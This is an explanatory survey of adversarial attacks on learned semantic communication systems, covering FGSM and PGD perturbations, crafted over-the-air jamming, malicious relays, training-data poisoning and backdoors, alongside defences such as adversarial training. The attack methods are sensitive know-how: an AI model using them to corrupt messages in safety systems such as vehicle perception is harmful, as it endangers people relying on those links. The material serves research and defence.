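# Adversarial corruption of learned messages in semantic communication, and how encoders are hardened against it

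## Messages made by learned encoders and the ways to corrupt them

Semantic communication uses a learned model to extract and send what a receiver needs for its task, instead of an exact copy of the data. The sender's semantic encoder turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a short list of numbers called the message representation. The receiver's semantic decoder turns that list into a reconstruction of the input or directly into a decision. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication*, trace the idea to Warren Weaver, who extended Claude Shannon's theory of communication from the delivery of symbols to the delivery of meaning. Engineers study it mainly for wireless links, where it saves bandwidth. Because a trained model selects the content, an attacker who misleads the model can falsify a message without damaging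 it in transit.

### From the camera to the brakes

A roadside camera might warn approaching vehicles about people on the road. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. The camera's encoder, a neural network, passes them through a series of layers ending in a bottleneck, a layer that outputs only 16 numbers. The transmitter scales these numbers to a fixed power and sends them. The radio channel weakens the signal and adds noise, so the vehicle receives 16 slightly different numbers. Its decoder uses them to compute the probability that someone is standing ahead, and the vehicle brakes if this exceeds a threshold. The engineers trained the encoder and decoder together, so the numbers have meaning only for this pair, and no single number represents a quantity such as the distance to the nearest person.

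A classical link handles compression, error correction and recognition separately. A compressor shrinks the picture by fixed rules, and an error-correcting code adds redundant bits that let the receiver repair bits flipped by noise. The vehicle either recovers the compressed picture exactly and then runs recognition on it, or fails to decode it and can ask for it again. A crafted picture could still mislead the vehicle's recognition model, but the vehicle would have the picture and could run a second model on it or store it for a human to inspect. If it had received only the 16 numbers, it would have very little to re-examine.

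DeepJSCC (deep joint source-channel coding), one of the two standard test beds, is the usual choice for images. It merges compression and error protection into one network. In the notation of Zhang, Shao and colleagues, the encoder *f* maps a picture *x* directly to transmitted symbols *z*. The receiver obtains *r* = |*h*|*z* + *ω*, where *h* is the channel gain and *ω* is random noise, and the decoder *g* produces the reconstruction *x̂* = *g*(*r*). Engineers train *f* and *g* together, with the noise included, to minimize the average distortion between *x* and *x̂*.

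DeepSC does the same for text, using the Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Slim, Tajeddine and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Defend?*, give the dimensions of a typical version:

1. The system cuts a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words), with room for 40, and an embedding layer turns each token into 128 numbers.
2. Three Transformer layers mix information between the tokens and again give 128 numbers for each.
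3. A channel encoder squeezes the 128 numbers to 16, which go out over the channel.
4. At the receiver a channel decoder expands the 16 numbers back to 128, and a Transformer decoder scores every word in the vocabulary for each position.

Each token here is represented by 16 numbers, so a full block of 40 tokens takes 640. The imaginary camera needs far fewer because its message only has to convey the answer to one question. Training lowers the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct word. Slim and colleagues trained their models on debates from the European and British parliaments. In other experiments, they replaced the text decoder with a classifier that judges whether a review is positive or negative.

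Suppose the camera rounds each of its 16 numbers to 8 bits, appends a checksum to the resulting 128 bits, encrypts the packet and signs it. Someone walks past in a coat whose printed pattern happens to push the encoder towards the 16 numbers of an empty road. The checksum matches, the packet decrypts correctly and the signature is valid. These mechanisms compare what arrived with what the transmitter sent, but the encoder's output was already wrong before it was sent. *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls encryption, authentication and error control necessary but insufficient. It adds that packet delivery and bit error rates can stay within normal bounds during such a failure, so the network operator gets no alarm.

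Basic DeepJSCC lacks even a checksum. It transmits continuous values, and noise alters every one of them, so the receiver has no exact bit string to verify and can mistake tampering in transit for ordinary noise.

### Four points of entry

Message poisoning is the corruption of the message representation at run time by a crafted input, such as the printed coat, an altered image file or a reworded sentence. The attacker needs no access to the camera, the radio or the vehicle. Knowing the model helps, though, because most published attacks use its gradient to find which small changes do the most harm.

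An attacker can also add altered pictures to the encoder's training data, which can change what the numbers it produces mean. When many devices train a shared model by contributing updates, an attacker can do the same by submitting poisoned updates. Zhang, Liang and colleagues describe a gradual version, in which these updates shift the mapping from data to message a little at a time while the link still delivers every bit correctly. A backdoor is the targeted version, in which the attacker uses training to plant behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

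Other attacks alter the vector itself, inside the sending device or on the air, rather than the scene or the training data. Slim and colleagues assume an attacker inside the device, such as a malicious program that shares hardware with the encoder or tampered firmware between two stages of the pipeline. An outsider can use published model weights to work out the harmful change in advance, but still needs access to the inside of the sending device to inject it. Zhang, Shao and colleagues study an attacker who transmits a radio signal *s* so that the vehicle receives *r* + *s*. This attacker has less freedom than one inside the device, because bandwidth, interference and the signal's path all affect what reaches the receiver.

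The last point of entry is the sender. An attacker who controls a camera can run the unmodified encoder on an old picture of an empty road, or skip the encoder and transmit any 16 numbers that decode to "clear". The message still carries a valid signature because the camera holds the key. Unlike the attackers in most robustness experiments, this attacker does not need to keep the change small.

Some systems also depend on knowledge bases, stores of background information that sender and receiver both hold, so that a message can omit what both already have (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Semantic Communication Networks*). Tampering with the receiver's copy makes an unaltered message decode wrongly.

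These knowledge bases are one reason "poisoning" is ambiguous in this field. Zhang, Liang and colleagues apply it both to training data and to the shared knowledge a system consults while it runs. For crafted inputs they prefer "adversarial perturbation", while Slim and colleagues write "adversarial semantic noise". For defence, the important distinction is whether the attack changes the model's weights. Training-data poisoning does, so the fault persists even on unaltered inputs until someone finds it and retrains the model. Message poisoning leaves the weights as they were, and the camera works again once the coat is out of view.

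### Measuring the attack and the damage

Robustness has a definition only relative to a stated attacker. Zhang, Liang and colleagues give the usual form. For an input *x* with correct answer *y*, a model *f* and a set *S*(*x*) of permitted changes, the robust loss is

L_rob(*x*, *y*) = sup over *δ* in *S*(*x*) of ℓ(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*),

which is the worst error that any permitted change *δ* can cause. Averaging this over the data gives the robust risk. A system that does well against one set of changes may do badly against a larger one, or one of a different shape.

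Researchers usually describe the set by a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a perturbation budget ε, the largest size they allow. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary length (the square root of the sum of squared changes), and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The same budget can allow much stronger attacks under one norm than under another. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, an attacker may change all 16 of the camera's numbers by 0.3 each, a change of ℓ2 length 1.2. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, an attacker who spreads the change evenly may change each number by only 0.075. Slim and colleagues use 0.3 with both norms in different experiments, so their attackers differ greatly in strength. A budget for one layer also doesn't carry over to another, because layers differ in scale and in how many numbers they hold.

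The standard measure of channel quality is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is signal power divided by noise power, expressed in decibels. At 0 dB the two are equal, at 9 dB the signal is about eight times as strong as the noise, and at 10 dB it is ten times as strong. Experiments commonly simulate two kinds of channel. One adds only random noise, and the other, Rayleigh fading, also varies the signal strength at random, as reflections do in a city street.

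If the camera scales its numbers to an average power of 1, channel noise at 9 dB has a power of about 0.126 per number. An attacker who moves every number by 0.3 adds a power of 0.09, which is less than the noise the system routinely handles. If such an attack does more harm than noise, the reason must be its direction, because random noise rarely pushes all 16 numbers in the way that does the most harm.

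How well an attacker can find that direction depends on what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and watch outputs, or build the attack on a similar model and hope it transfers. An adaptive attacker designs the attack around the defence in place. Zhang, Shao and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who can also observe the received signal before choosing what to add. This is a worst case, since few real jammers could do the same.

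The measures of harm also have limitations. Task accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is the closest to what a vehicle's passengers care about, but it has to be compared with chance, which is 0.50 for a balanced choice between two classes. For images, many studies report mean squared error, the average squared difference between original and reconstructed values. This error barely changes if a decoder replaces a distant pedestrian, 10 pixels wide and 20 tall, with asphalt, because that alters only 0.4% of the small picture above. Zhang, Shao and colleagues instead look for the least attack power that produces a given distortion, so a higher figure means a more robust system.

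The usual score for text is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts the words and phrases that a reconstruction shares with the original. BLEU-1 counts only single words, so if "the road is clear" arrives as "the road is closed", three words in four match and the score is 0.75. BLEU-4 also counts runs of up to four words and is much stricter. Slim and colleagues report BLEU-1, while *SignDeepSC* (2026), which adds a compact signature of the meaning to each DeepSC message, reports BLEU-4, so their scores are not directly comparable. *SignDeepSC* also reports a similarity score computed by a language model. Under one attack, its system scored 0.233 on BLEU-4 and 0.631 on similarity, so the loss could look severe by the first measure and moderate by the second.

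### How far the technology has come

Semantic communication exists mostly in simulations and prototypes, though Guo and colleagues mention a field test network that ran it over existing 4G links. Its proponents hope to see it adopted in 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, and must persuade 3GPP, the partnership that writes the specifications. In March 2026, 3GPP approved its first study of what 6G should be able to do, the technical report TR 22.870 (3GPP, 2026). Zhang, Shao and colleagues count two semantic communication use cases in it.

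*Semantic Radio Access Networks* (2025) lists a use case much like the roadside camera, "AI-driven multi-vehicle cooperative perception", among the successes of semantic communication at 3GPP. In the June 2025 draft of 3GPP's *Study on 6G Use Cases and Service Requirements* (2025), a vehicle that cannot see part of the road requests help from the network. The base station authenticates it and selects other vehicles nearby. Their AI encoders turn sensor data into "semantic features", including the size, position and speed of objects, and the first vehicle's decoder combines these with its own data into a complete map. The draft also has the base station verify the data from the helping vehicles to prevent malicious attacks, but does not explain how. Authentication would not be enough, since a properly registered vehicle can still send a false message.

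A use case in a study does not oblige anyone to build it. The draft drew only one potential requirement from this use case, that the network support efficient collaboration between devices, and did not mention learned encoders. The AI requirements in 3GPP's *Pseudo-CR on End Of Drafting AI tables for approval* (2026), a set of proposed tables from February that year, cover AI agents, assistants and model training but do not mention semantic communication. Binding specifications are further off. According to the *6G Progress Report* (2026) from GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, formal standard-writing for 6G began only in March 2026, and the target for completing its second stage is March 2028. A technical report on semantic communication for connected devices from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, was still a draft in ITU's *Requirement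 and Architectural Analysis for Semantic Communication Services for IoT* (2026).

The first commercial uses may well be in control signals, such as channel feedback, the measurements that a phone returns to the base station about its radio link. *Towards Native AI in 6G Standardization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a roadmap by supporters of the technology, reports that Qualcomm, ZTE and Lenovo all want joint source-channel coding for this feedback. The roadmap starts with such signals and moves to users' data later. It also describes AI agents that send one another intents and tokens instead of raw data, as a scenario for 6G networks rather than a working product.

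### Rival views on protection

Guo and colleagues hold the common view that barely perceptible changes can drastically alter what learned encoders extract or learned decoders reconstruct. Slim and colleagues favour adversarial training, which trains the system on inputs or internal vectors altered to raise its error, but they find that its success depends heavily on where in the pipeline they apply it. Designers of codebook systems, which transmit only an index into a finite list of learned vectors, try to protect them by limiting what a message can express. Zhang, Shao and colleagues argue that training on a noisy channel already gives the decoder much of the protection it needs, and that semantic systems can withstand stronger attacks than classical ones.

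## The case that learned encoders are easily misled

Computer vision researchers have found that a change too faint for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify a picture if someone tailors the change to that network. Semantic encoders and decoders are also neural networks, so most security researchers expect them to share the weakness. Nan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Physical-layer Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-based Semantic Communications*, call these systems "extremely vulnerable" to attacks over the air, and blame both the openness of radio channels and the fragility of neural models. According to the survey *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks* (2026), several earlier studies found that minor changes to the input or to the message representation considerably impaired what the receiver reconstructed, even over a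 good channel.

The argument also rests on compression. If the patterned coat makes the roadside camera send the numbers for an empty road, the braking system, pedestrian counter and accident log all go wrong, and no better decoder could repair the error. Zhang, Liang and colleagues also warn that a small distortion can grow as it passes through the channel, the shared knowledge and the receiver's tasks.

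However, a partial shift in the message need not harm every task. *Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes an earlier method that exploited the shared layers of multi-task models to attack several tasks jointly, and did more damage than attacks built for a single task. The paper instead aims to break one chosen task and leave the others intact. On a road, this could be more dangerous than a joint attack, because a failure in pedestrian detection could go unnoticed for longer if lane detection and traffic counts stayed correct.

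### From a loss function to an attack

An attacker leaves a model's trained weights alone and changes its input to raise the loss that training lowered. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Semantic Communications with Masked VQ-VAE Enabled Codebook*, describe the attack on a picture *x* as the search for the change *δ*, within the budget ε, that raises ℓ(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) the most. The result would be the robust loss defined earlier, where *f* is the whole chain from encoder to decoder and *y* is the correct label, or the original picture if the system's job is to reconstruct it. Finding the exact change is impractical for a large network, so attackers approximate it.

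For a small change, the loss is close to a straight line:

ℓ(*x* + *δ*) ≈ ℓ(*x*) + *g*₁*δ*₁ + *g*₂*δ*₂ + … + *g*ₙ*δ*ₙ.

The gradient *g* has one entry for each value in the picture, and the entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The attacker cannot alter ℓ(*x*), so only the sum matters. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each *δ*ᵢ may lie anywhere between −ε and ε regardless of the others. The sum is therefore largest when every value moves by the full ε, upwards where its gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative:

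*δ* = ε · sign(*g*).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). With a gradient of (0.5, −0.01, 0.2) and ε = 0.1, the change is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and the predicted rise in loss is 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.01 + 0.2) = 0.071. The middle value contributes almost nothing but still moves by the full amount, because this norm limits each value's change separately. An ℓ2 limit applies to the combined size of the changes, so the best change is proportional to the gradient.

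The straight line is accurate only close to the original picture. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₖ + α · sign(*g*ₖ)).

The step size is α, and the projection Π moves any value more than ε from the original back to a distance of exactly ε. Hu and colleagues choose α so that the steps add up to more than ε, which lets the attack use the full range of allowed changes. PGD usually finds a more harmful change than FGSM, but it isn't guaranteed to find the worst one. An encoder's accuracy under PGD is therefore an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy.

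### Why tiny changes add up

Consider one internal number of an encoder, a feature that is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a 32-by-32 colour picture. Every weight has size 0.01. Values run from 0 to 1, and the attacker may change each by at most ε = 0.016, about four of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. If each change takes the sign of its weight, all the contributions add up:

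3,072 × 0.01 × 0.016 ≈ 0.49.

If a coin toss decides each sign, most contributions cancel. The typical (root-mean-square) shift is then

√3,072 × 0.01 × 0.016 ≈ 0.009.

Both versions change every value by the same amount, but the aligned one moves the feature about 55 times as far (√3,072). Random changes would have to be about 0.89 per value to match it, which would destroy the picture.

The advantage grows with the size of the picture, and would be about 388 for the roadside camera's 150,528 values. In general, it equals the sum of the absolute weights divided by the square root of the sum of their squares, so it shrinks when a feature depends mainly on a few pixels. Compression does not automatically protect the encoder, because each number in a short message has to summarize the whole picture and so tends to depend on many pixels.

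The effect of a 0.49 shift depends on how much the feature normally differs between an occupied road and an empty one. The attack achieves little if that difference is 5, but it can reverse the answer if the difference is 0.3. Real encoders also stack many layers with non-linear steps between them, which can magnify or absorb a shift. The linear example explains why sensitivity is plausible, but only experiments can show how sensitive a trained encoder is.

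### What attackers at each end need to know

Hu and colleagues distinguish "semantic noise" that an attacker computes separately for each picture at the sender from a universal disturbance that the attacker adds at the receiver.

An attacker at the sender can see the picture and fit the change to it. In one scenario, someone downloads a set of images, adds a faint disturbance to each, and uploads the set again for others to use. Computing the disturbance requires the picture, the correct answer and the model's gradient, but no radio equipment or knowledge of the channel's current state. Partial knowledge may be enough. *Will 6G be Semantic Communications?* (2024) places "gray-box" attackers, who know part of the system, between the white-box and black-box cases.

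An attacker with a transmitter near the receiver has a harder problem, because they usually don't know which message is being sent and can't receive it and compute a response before it ends. They look instead for one disturbance that misleads the decoder on most messages. Hu and colleagues compute harmful changes for many recorded signals, average them, and scale the result to the power budget. Averaging preserves only what the changes have in common, so the method works to the extent that the decoder is vulnerable in the same directions for different messages. The attacker still needs the decoder model, a set of received signals with their correct answers, and simulated channels, but not the current message or channel state. *ROME* (2025) replaces the average with a neural network that turns random numbers into jamming signals and adapts them to the available power.

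The attacker's separate channel to the receiver weakens the attack further, because it rotates the signal's phase by an angle the attacker may not know. In the linear approximation, a rotation by *φ* multiplies the intended effect by cos *φ*, so 90 degrees cancels the effect and 180 degrees reverses it, which helps the receiver. The attacker also gains less from aligning the change. By the square-root rule, if a decision depends equally on the camera's 16 message numbers, an aligned change has only four times the effect of a random one of the same size, compared with 388 times at the pixels.

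### Experiments on images

Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2022), in *Is Semantic Communications Secure?*, attacked both ends of a semantic communication system. They used MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. Their encoder turned each picture into 40 numbers and sent them over a simulated channel with random noise at 5 dB. A decoder rebuilt the picture, and a classifier then identified the digit. The team alternated between training the encoder and decoder together and training the classifier, so the classifier learned from pictures the channel had already degraded.

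An FGSM change of strength 0.3 to the input pictures cut the classifier's accuracy to 0.11, barely above the 0.10 expected from guessing among ten digits. The mean squared error of the rebuilt pictures was 0.09, which Sagduyu and colleagues describe as small. They conclude that an attack can destroy the meaning of a picture that still looks much like the original. But the error was nearly five times the 0.019 measured without an attack, so the attack did degrade the pictures. A receiver could not use the error to detect this, because computing it requires the original. The attacker was also allowed a large change. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.3 is about 77 of the 255 brightness steps, which a person would see at once, although the digit would probably remain legible.

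The team then attacked the received signal with a disturbance crafted from the gradient of the decoder and classifier. This reduced accuracy sharply even at low power, while random jamming had little effect unless it was much stronger than the receiver's own noise. This comparison supports the common view better than the drop to 0.11 does, because it separates the effect of a disturbance's direction from that of its strength. Attacking both the picture and the signal did the most damage. A picture change of strength 0.1 survived transmission and reduced the radio power the attacker needed to push accuracy below a given level.

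This attacker computed each disturbance from the signal being attacked. Nan and colleagues asked how much an attacker could do without knowing that signal. They trained a small network, SemAdv, to turn random numbers into interference that would make the receiver misread one class of picture but not the others. Training rewarded errors on the target class and penalized errors on the rest. It also rewarded variety among the interference signals, to make them harder to detect.

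The team tested the attack on MNIST and on ten-class sets of photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, over a simulated fading channel at 10 dB. Accuracy fell by 17 percentage points for the digit 2, by 18 for birds in CIFAR-10, by 60 for frogs in ImageNet, and by less than 10 for each of the other classes. When the team instead trained the attack to make the system give one chosen answer for every picture, its success rate reached 100% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. An older universal attack did more damage overall, but on CIFAR-10 it made the system assign almost every picture to the same class, which an operator would soon notice.

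Nan and colleagues call SemAdv imperceptible because the rebuilt pictures lost little quality, but the interference was not faint by the standards of radio engineering. In the main tests, its power was 4 dB below the signal's, or about 40% of it, compared with 10% for ordinary noise at an SNR of 10 dB. A receiver that measured the total disturbance would find an effective SNR of about 3 dB instead of the expected 10 dB, though the drop might be mistaken for a bad link.

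The successors of 2026 use harder images and, for changes to the picture, much smaller budgets. In *TwinViT-DeepJSCC*, Fallahreyhani, Azmi and colleagues (2026) used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and allowed changes of 8 brightness steps out of 255, roughly a tenth of the 2022 budget. Their undefended system reconstructed pictures poorly under a 20-step PGD attack even at high SNR, which fits the claim that the fault arises in the encoder, where a cleaner channel cannot correct it. They also attacked the signal with a crafted waveform and with random jamming, each at a tenth of the sender's power. The crafted waveform generally did more harm, which repeats the 2022 result on a harder task. Another attack they tested estimates a useful direction from the system's output scores alone, so keeping the weights secret does not remove the threat.

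*Energy-Efficient Risk-Constrained Adaptive Semantic Communications Under Uncertain Adversarial Threats* (2026), by much of the same team, reports that an undefended system's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was about 0.19 under the strongest over-the-air attack, compared with 0.01 for random guessing. The attacker transmitted with about 16% of the sender's power, but knew the transceiver, the classifier and the current state of the channel. The paper also formulates a combined attack on the picture and the signal but tests the two attacks only separately, so it does not show whether the combined effect reported in 2022 also occurs with photographs.

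Sagduyu, Erpek and Yener (2026), in *AI-Native Task-Oriented Semantic Communications over a Relay*, put the attacker inside the network. A source encodes a CIFAR-10 image for transmission over 16 channel uses, and a relay halfway along the path processes the signal and forwards it. The destination combines the relay's signal with a weaker one received directly from the source. The relay raised accuracy by up to 42 percentage points when it behaved honestly. In the attack, it added a disturbance generated by a network with only 51,000 parameters. This network was trained with full knowledge of the destination's classifier to make the classifier's outputs uncertain and different from the normal ones. Once trained, the network needed no labels and computed no gradients.

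The attack reduced accuracy by up to 89.42% relative to the system without an attack. At that extreme, a receiver that had been right 80% of the time would be right about 8% of the time. The result shows how much accuracy a system can lose by trusting a relay, but it is less informative about how sensitive the decoder is to small disturbances. Training penalized large disturbances without capping them, and the only firm limit was the relay's total transmit power, so the disturbance could displace part of the genuine message.

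All these experiments used simulated channels. Together, they are good evidence that a crafted disturbance does more harm than random noise of equal power, but weaker evidence about real attackers, who would have to cope with unknown phases, imperfect timing and models they had never seen.

### Attacks on text

An attacker can change pixel values by 0.016 but can't change a word such as "closed" by so small an amount. Any change to a sentence is visible, as Hu and colleagues point out, so the attacker has to make it look innocent. Zhang, Liang and colleagues list paraphrase, reordering and ambiguous context among the ways to steer a model while keeping the text valid. *A Robust Deep Learning Enabled Semantic Communication System for Text* (2022) adds cruder changes, such as an extra character or punctuation mark, which it calls literal modifications.

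The attacker can still use the gradient to choose a replacement word. Replacing a word replaces its embedding vector, so the linearized loss changes by *g* · (*e*_new − *e*_old), where *e*_old and *e*_new are the two embeddings and *g* is the gradient at that position. This gives a quick estimate of which acceptable synonym would do the most harm. An attacker without the model can try different wordings and watch the output. In either case, the perturbation budget no longer has a simple definition, because the new wording must keep the same meaning, and only a person or another model can judge whether it does.

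Many experiments avoid the problem by attacking vectors instead of words. Slim and colleagues apply FGSM and PGD to the embeddings after the system has read the sentence. Their attacker can slightly shift all 5,120 numbers of a 40-token block, and the result generally doesn't correspond to any sentence. Replacing a word with a synonym changes the 128 numbers of one token, possibly by far more than the attack's budget allows. Neither kind of attack covers the other, so a system's score under embedding attacks does not measure how vulnerable it is to paraphrase. *SignDeepSC* also leaves the sentence unchanged. Its attacker knows the weights of the main path and alters the transmitted signal, but has no access to the side channel that carries the signature.

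Measuring an attack's success is also difficult, because BLEU scores word overlap rather than meaning. Suppose the original sentence is "the bridge is closed to lorries" and an attacker rewords it as "the bridge is shut to trucks". If the receiver reproduces the reworded sentence, four of its six words match the original and BLEU-1 is 0.67, although nobody has been misled. If the receiver instead outputs "the bridge is open to lorries", five words match and the score rises to 0.83. An experiment on crafted sentences therefore has to check that the attacker's wording preserved the original meaning and that the receiver's output did not.

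## The case for training encoders on attacked inputs

Ordinary training uses natural pictures or sentences, so the loss never penalizes an encoder for overreacting to the faint patterns that FGSM and PGD produce. Adversarial training corrects this by running the attacks during training. Hu and colleagues write the objective as

min over *θ* of (1/*I*) Σᵢ max over ‖*δ*ᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(*f*_θ(*x*ᵢ + *δ*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ),

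where *θ* stands for all the weights of the encoder and decoder and *I* is the number of training examples. The inner maximum is the robust loss defined earlier. The outer minimum is the designer's search for weights that keep the average of these losses low. Setting every *δ*ᵢ to zero gives ordinary training.

Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so the training loop alternates between the two problems:

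1. Take a batch of pictures with their correct answers.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run a few steps of PGD on each picture, passing it through the encoder, the simulated channel and the decoder.
3. Hold the altered pictures fixed and adjust the weights slightly to lower the loss on them. The correct answer stays the same as before the attack. For systems that rebuild pictures, Fallahreyhani and colleagues use the unaltered picture as the target, so the system learns to undo the attack.
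4. Take the next batch and compute new attacks, because the old ones do less harm once the weights have changed.

If step 2 found the true worst case, step 3 would move the weights in the direction that lowers the worst-case loss fastest. PGD only finds a strong attack, so the system trains against an underestimate of that loss. Training also takes about six times the usual computation, because five PGD steps require five passes forward and back through the network before the pass that updates the weights. The extra computation is needed only during training, so the roadside camera's encoder would run as fast as before and still send 16 numbers.

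### Why hardening costs clean accuracy

In a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact solution. Let the label *y* be +1 for a person on the road and −1 for an empty road, and let the classifier go by the sign of *w*·*x* + *b*. Its margin, *y*(*w*·*x* + *b*), is positive when the answer is correct. A change *δ* adds *y*(*w*·*δ*) to the margin. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the worst change is again a full move of ε in the harmful direction, which costs the classifier ε|*w*ᵢ| per feature. The worst-case margin is therefore

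*y*(*w*·*x* + *b*) − ε‖*w*‖₁,

where ‖*w*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training here amounts to ordinary training with this amount subtracted from every margin. A feature deserves weight only if it adds more to the margin than the attacker can take away.

Suppose ε is 0.3 and the classifier has one strong feature and 100 weak ones. The strong feature is 1 for a person and −1 for an empty road, but has the wrong sign in 10% of pictures. Each weak feature averages 0.1 for a person and −0.1 for an empty road, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5. When the strong feature is correct, each unit of weight on it adds 1 to the margin and lets the attacker subtract 0.3, for a net gain of 0.7. Each unit of weight on a weak feature adds only 0.1 on average and still lets the attacker subtract 0.3, for a net loss of 0.2. The attack reverses the average sign of the weak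 features, so hardening sets their weights to zero.

Those 100 features were useful, though. Averaging them cancels most of their noise, and the average alone identifies the right class 97.7% of the time. The best classifier using all 101 features is right on 98.8% of clean pictures but on fewer than 0.1% of attacked ones. The hardened classifier, which uses only the strong feature, is right on 90% of both, so its accuracy is almost 9 points lower on clean pictures and about 90 points higher on attacked ones.

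A deeper network could not avoid this tradeoff, because an attacker who lowers every weak feature by 0.2 changes their average from 0.1 to −0.1. The weak features of a person then look exactly like those of an empty road, so no decoder could tell them apart.

The accuracy lost to hardening depends on the attack budget ε. At ε = 0.05, the attack leaves half of each weak feature's average intact, so a hardened encoder would still use these features. Designers who train against a much larger attack than they will face therefore lose accuracy unnecessarily.

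Training on attacked inputs can substantially worsen a real text system's performance on clean ones. Slim and colleagues trained DeepSC against an attack on its encoder, which raised its BLEU score under that attack from about 0.10 to 0.64 but lowered its score on clean sentences by 0.26. If the attacked and clean scores are weighted by how often each case occurs, the gain offsets the loss only when attacks affect about a third of messages or more. Safety systems could justify hardening at much lower rates, because a single missed pedestrian may matter far more than many slightly garbled sentences.

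Deep encoders also don't drop unreliable features as completely as the linear example suggests. Hu and colleagues found that attacked pictures pushed an encoder's internal features to higher values and activated features that clean pictures rarely used. Adversarial training reduced the high values but didn't stop attacked pictures from activating the rarely used features. The team thinks this partly explains why adversarial training works but still performs poorly.

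### Stronger training for image encoders

Attacks generated during training cover only a sample of what an attacker could do, and a network may fit that sample too closely. To counter this, Hu and colleagues add a second inner maximum, this time over the weights:

min over *θ* of max over ‖*ν*‖ ≤ γ‖*θ*‖ of (1/*I*) Σᵢ max over ‖*δ*ᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(*f*_(θ+ν)(*x*ᵢ + *δ*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ).

The weight perturbation *ν* is a single harmful shift of the weights, shared by all the pictures, and γ limits its size to a fraction of the weights' size. If the weight vector has length 100 and γ is 0.01, the shift can have length at most 1. Training uses this shift to favour weights that still work well after small changes, whether or not an attacker could change the weights.

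The loop gains one step between the attack on the pictures and the update of the weights:

*ν* ← Π_γ(*ν* + η‖*θ*‖ · ∇L/‖∇L‖).

Here ∇L is the gradient of the average loss with respect to *ν*. Dividing it by its length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by ‖*θ*‖ fits the step to the scale of the weights. The step size is η, and Π_γ shortens *ν* if it exceeds the limit. The algorithm then updates *θ* to lower the loss at the weights shifted by *ν*.

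Weight perturbation can change which weights training chooses. Suppose one setting of a weight gives a loss of 0, but shifting the weight adds ten times the square of the shift. Another setting gives a loss of 0.1, but shifting the weight adds only half the square of the shift. Ordinary training would choose the first. If *ν* can shift the weight by up to 0.2, the worst losses become 0.4 and 0.12, so weight perturbation favours the second. A system that tolerates small errors in its weights may also tolerate attacks that differ slightly from the ones in training.

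Hu and colleagues tested their system on CIFAR-10 with a five-step PGD attack and a budget of 0.016, about four brightness steps. It classified 68.7% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 9.5% for a Transformer and 8.2% for a ResNet, another common type of image network. Random guessing would give 10%. Much of this gain may have other causes, since the system also hid parts of each picture and sent its message through a codebook. None of the comparisons removed the weight perturbation alone. The tests on clean pictures used versions without adversarial training, so its effect on clean accuracy is unknown.

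A shorter paper by the same team, *Robust Semantic Communications Against Semantic Noise* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), comes closer to isolating the effect of training. It compared one masked codebook system on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training, which included weight perturbation. The adversarially trained version was clearly more accurate under attack, and its advantage grew with the attack's strength. The main tests used five PGD steps and a budget of 0.012. The paper defines this budget in the ℓ2 norm, but its attack moves every value by the same amount, as an ℓ∞ attack does. The budget presumably applies to each value separately, because an ℓ2 change of 0.012 spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image would move each by only about a twentieth of one brightness step.

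Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RepObE*, instead changed how much each attacked picture counts in training. They first train an auxiliary model and average its raw class scores over all the clean pictures in each class. The result is a prototype, such as the typical pattern of scores for a ship. An attacked picture whose scores lie at distance *d* from the prototype of its true class receives the weight

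1 − exp(−*d*²/τ),

where τ controls how quickly the weight rises. With τ = 10, a picture at a squared distance of 1 gets a weight of 0.095 and one at a squared distance of 10 gets 0.632. The method then rescales the weights to average 1, which gives 0.26 and 1.74 in a batch containing just these two. Training thus concentrates on the pictures that the attack has moved furthest from where they belong.

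These weights apply to one of three terms in the loss, the one that penalizes differences between the system's predictions for the clean and attacked versions of a picture. An ordinary cross-entropy term on clean pictures helps preserve accuracy on them. A contrastive term pulls the internal vectors of the two versions together and pushes them away from those of other pictures. RepObE also shuffles the rows and columns of the message with a secret key, but this is meant to stop eavesdroppers from rebuilding the picture.

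The team compared RepObE with basic adversarial training and with TRADES, a 2019 method that also balances a clean loss against the difference between clean and attacked predictions. They used CIFAR-10 and a PGD attack with five steps of 0.0032 and a budget of 0.016. The best accuracy each method reached on attacked pictures, at SNRs from 7 to 23 dB, was:

| Training method | Channel with random noise only | Rayleigh fading channel |
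|---|---|---|
| RepObE | 73.0% | 71.0% |
| TRADES | 66.7% | 66.6% |
| Basic adversarial training | 67.6% | 59.4% |

Of the two older methods, basic adversarial training did slightly better than TRADES on channels with only random noise, but 7 points worse under fading. A defence chosen from tests on one kind of channel may therefore be the wrong choice for another.

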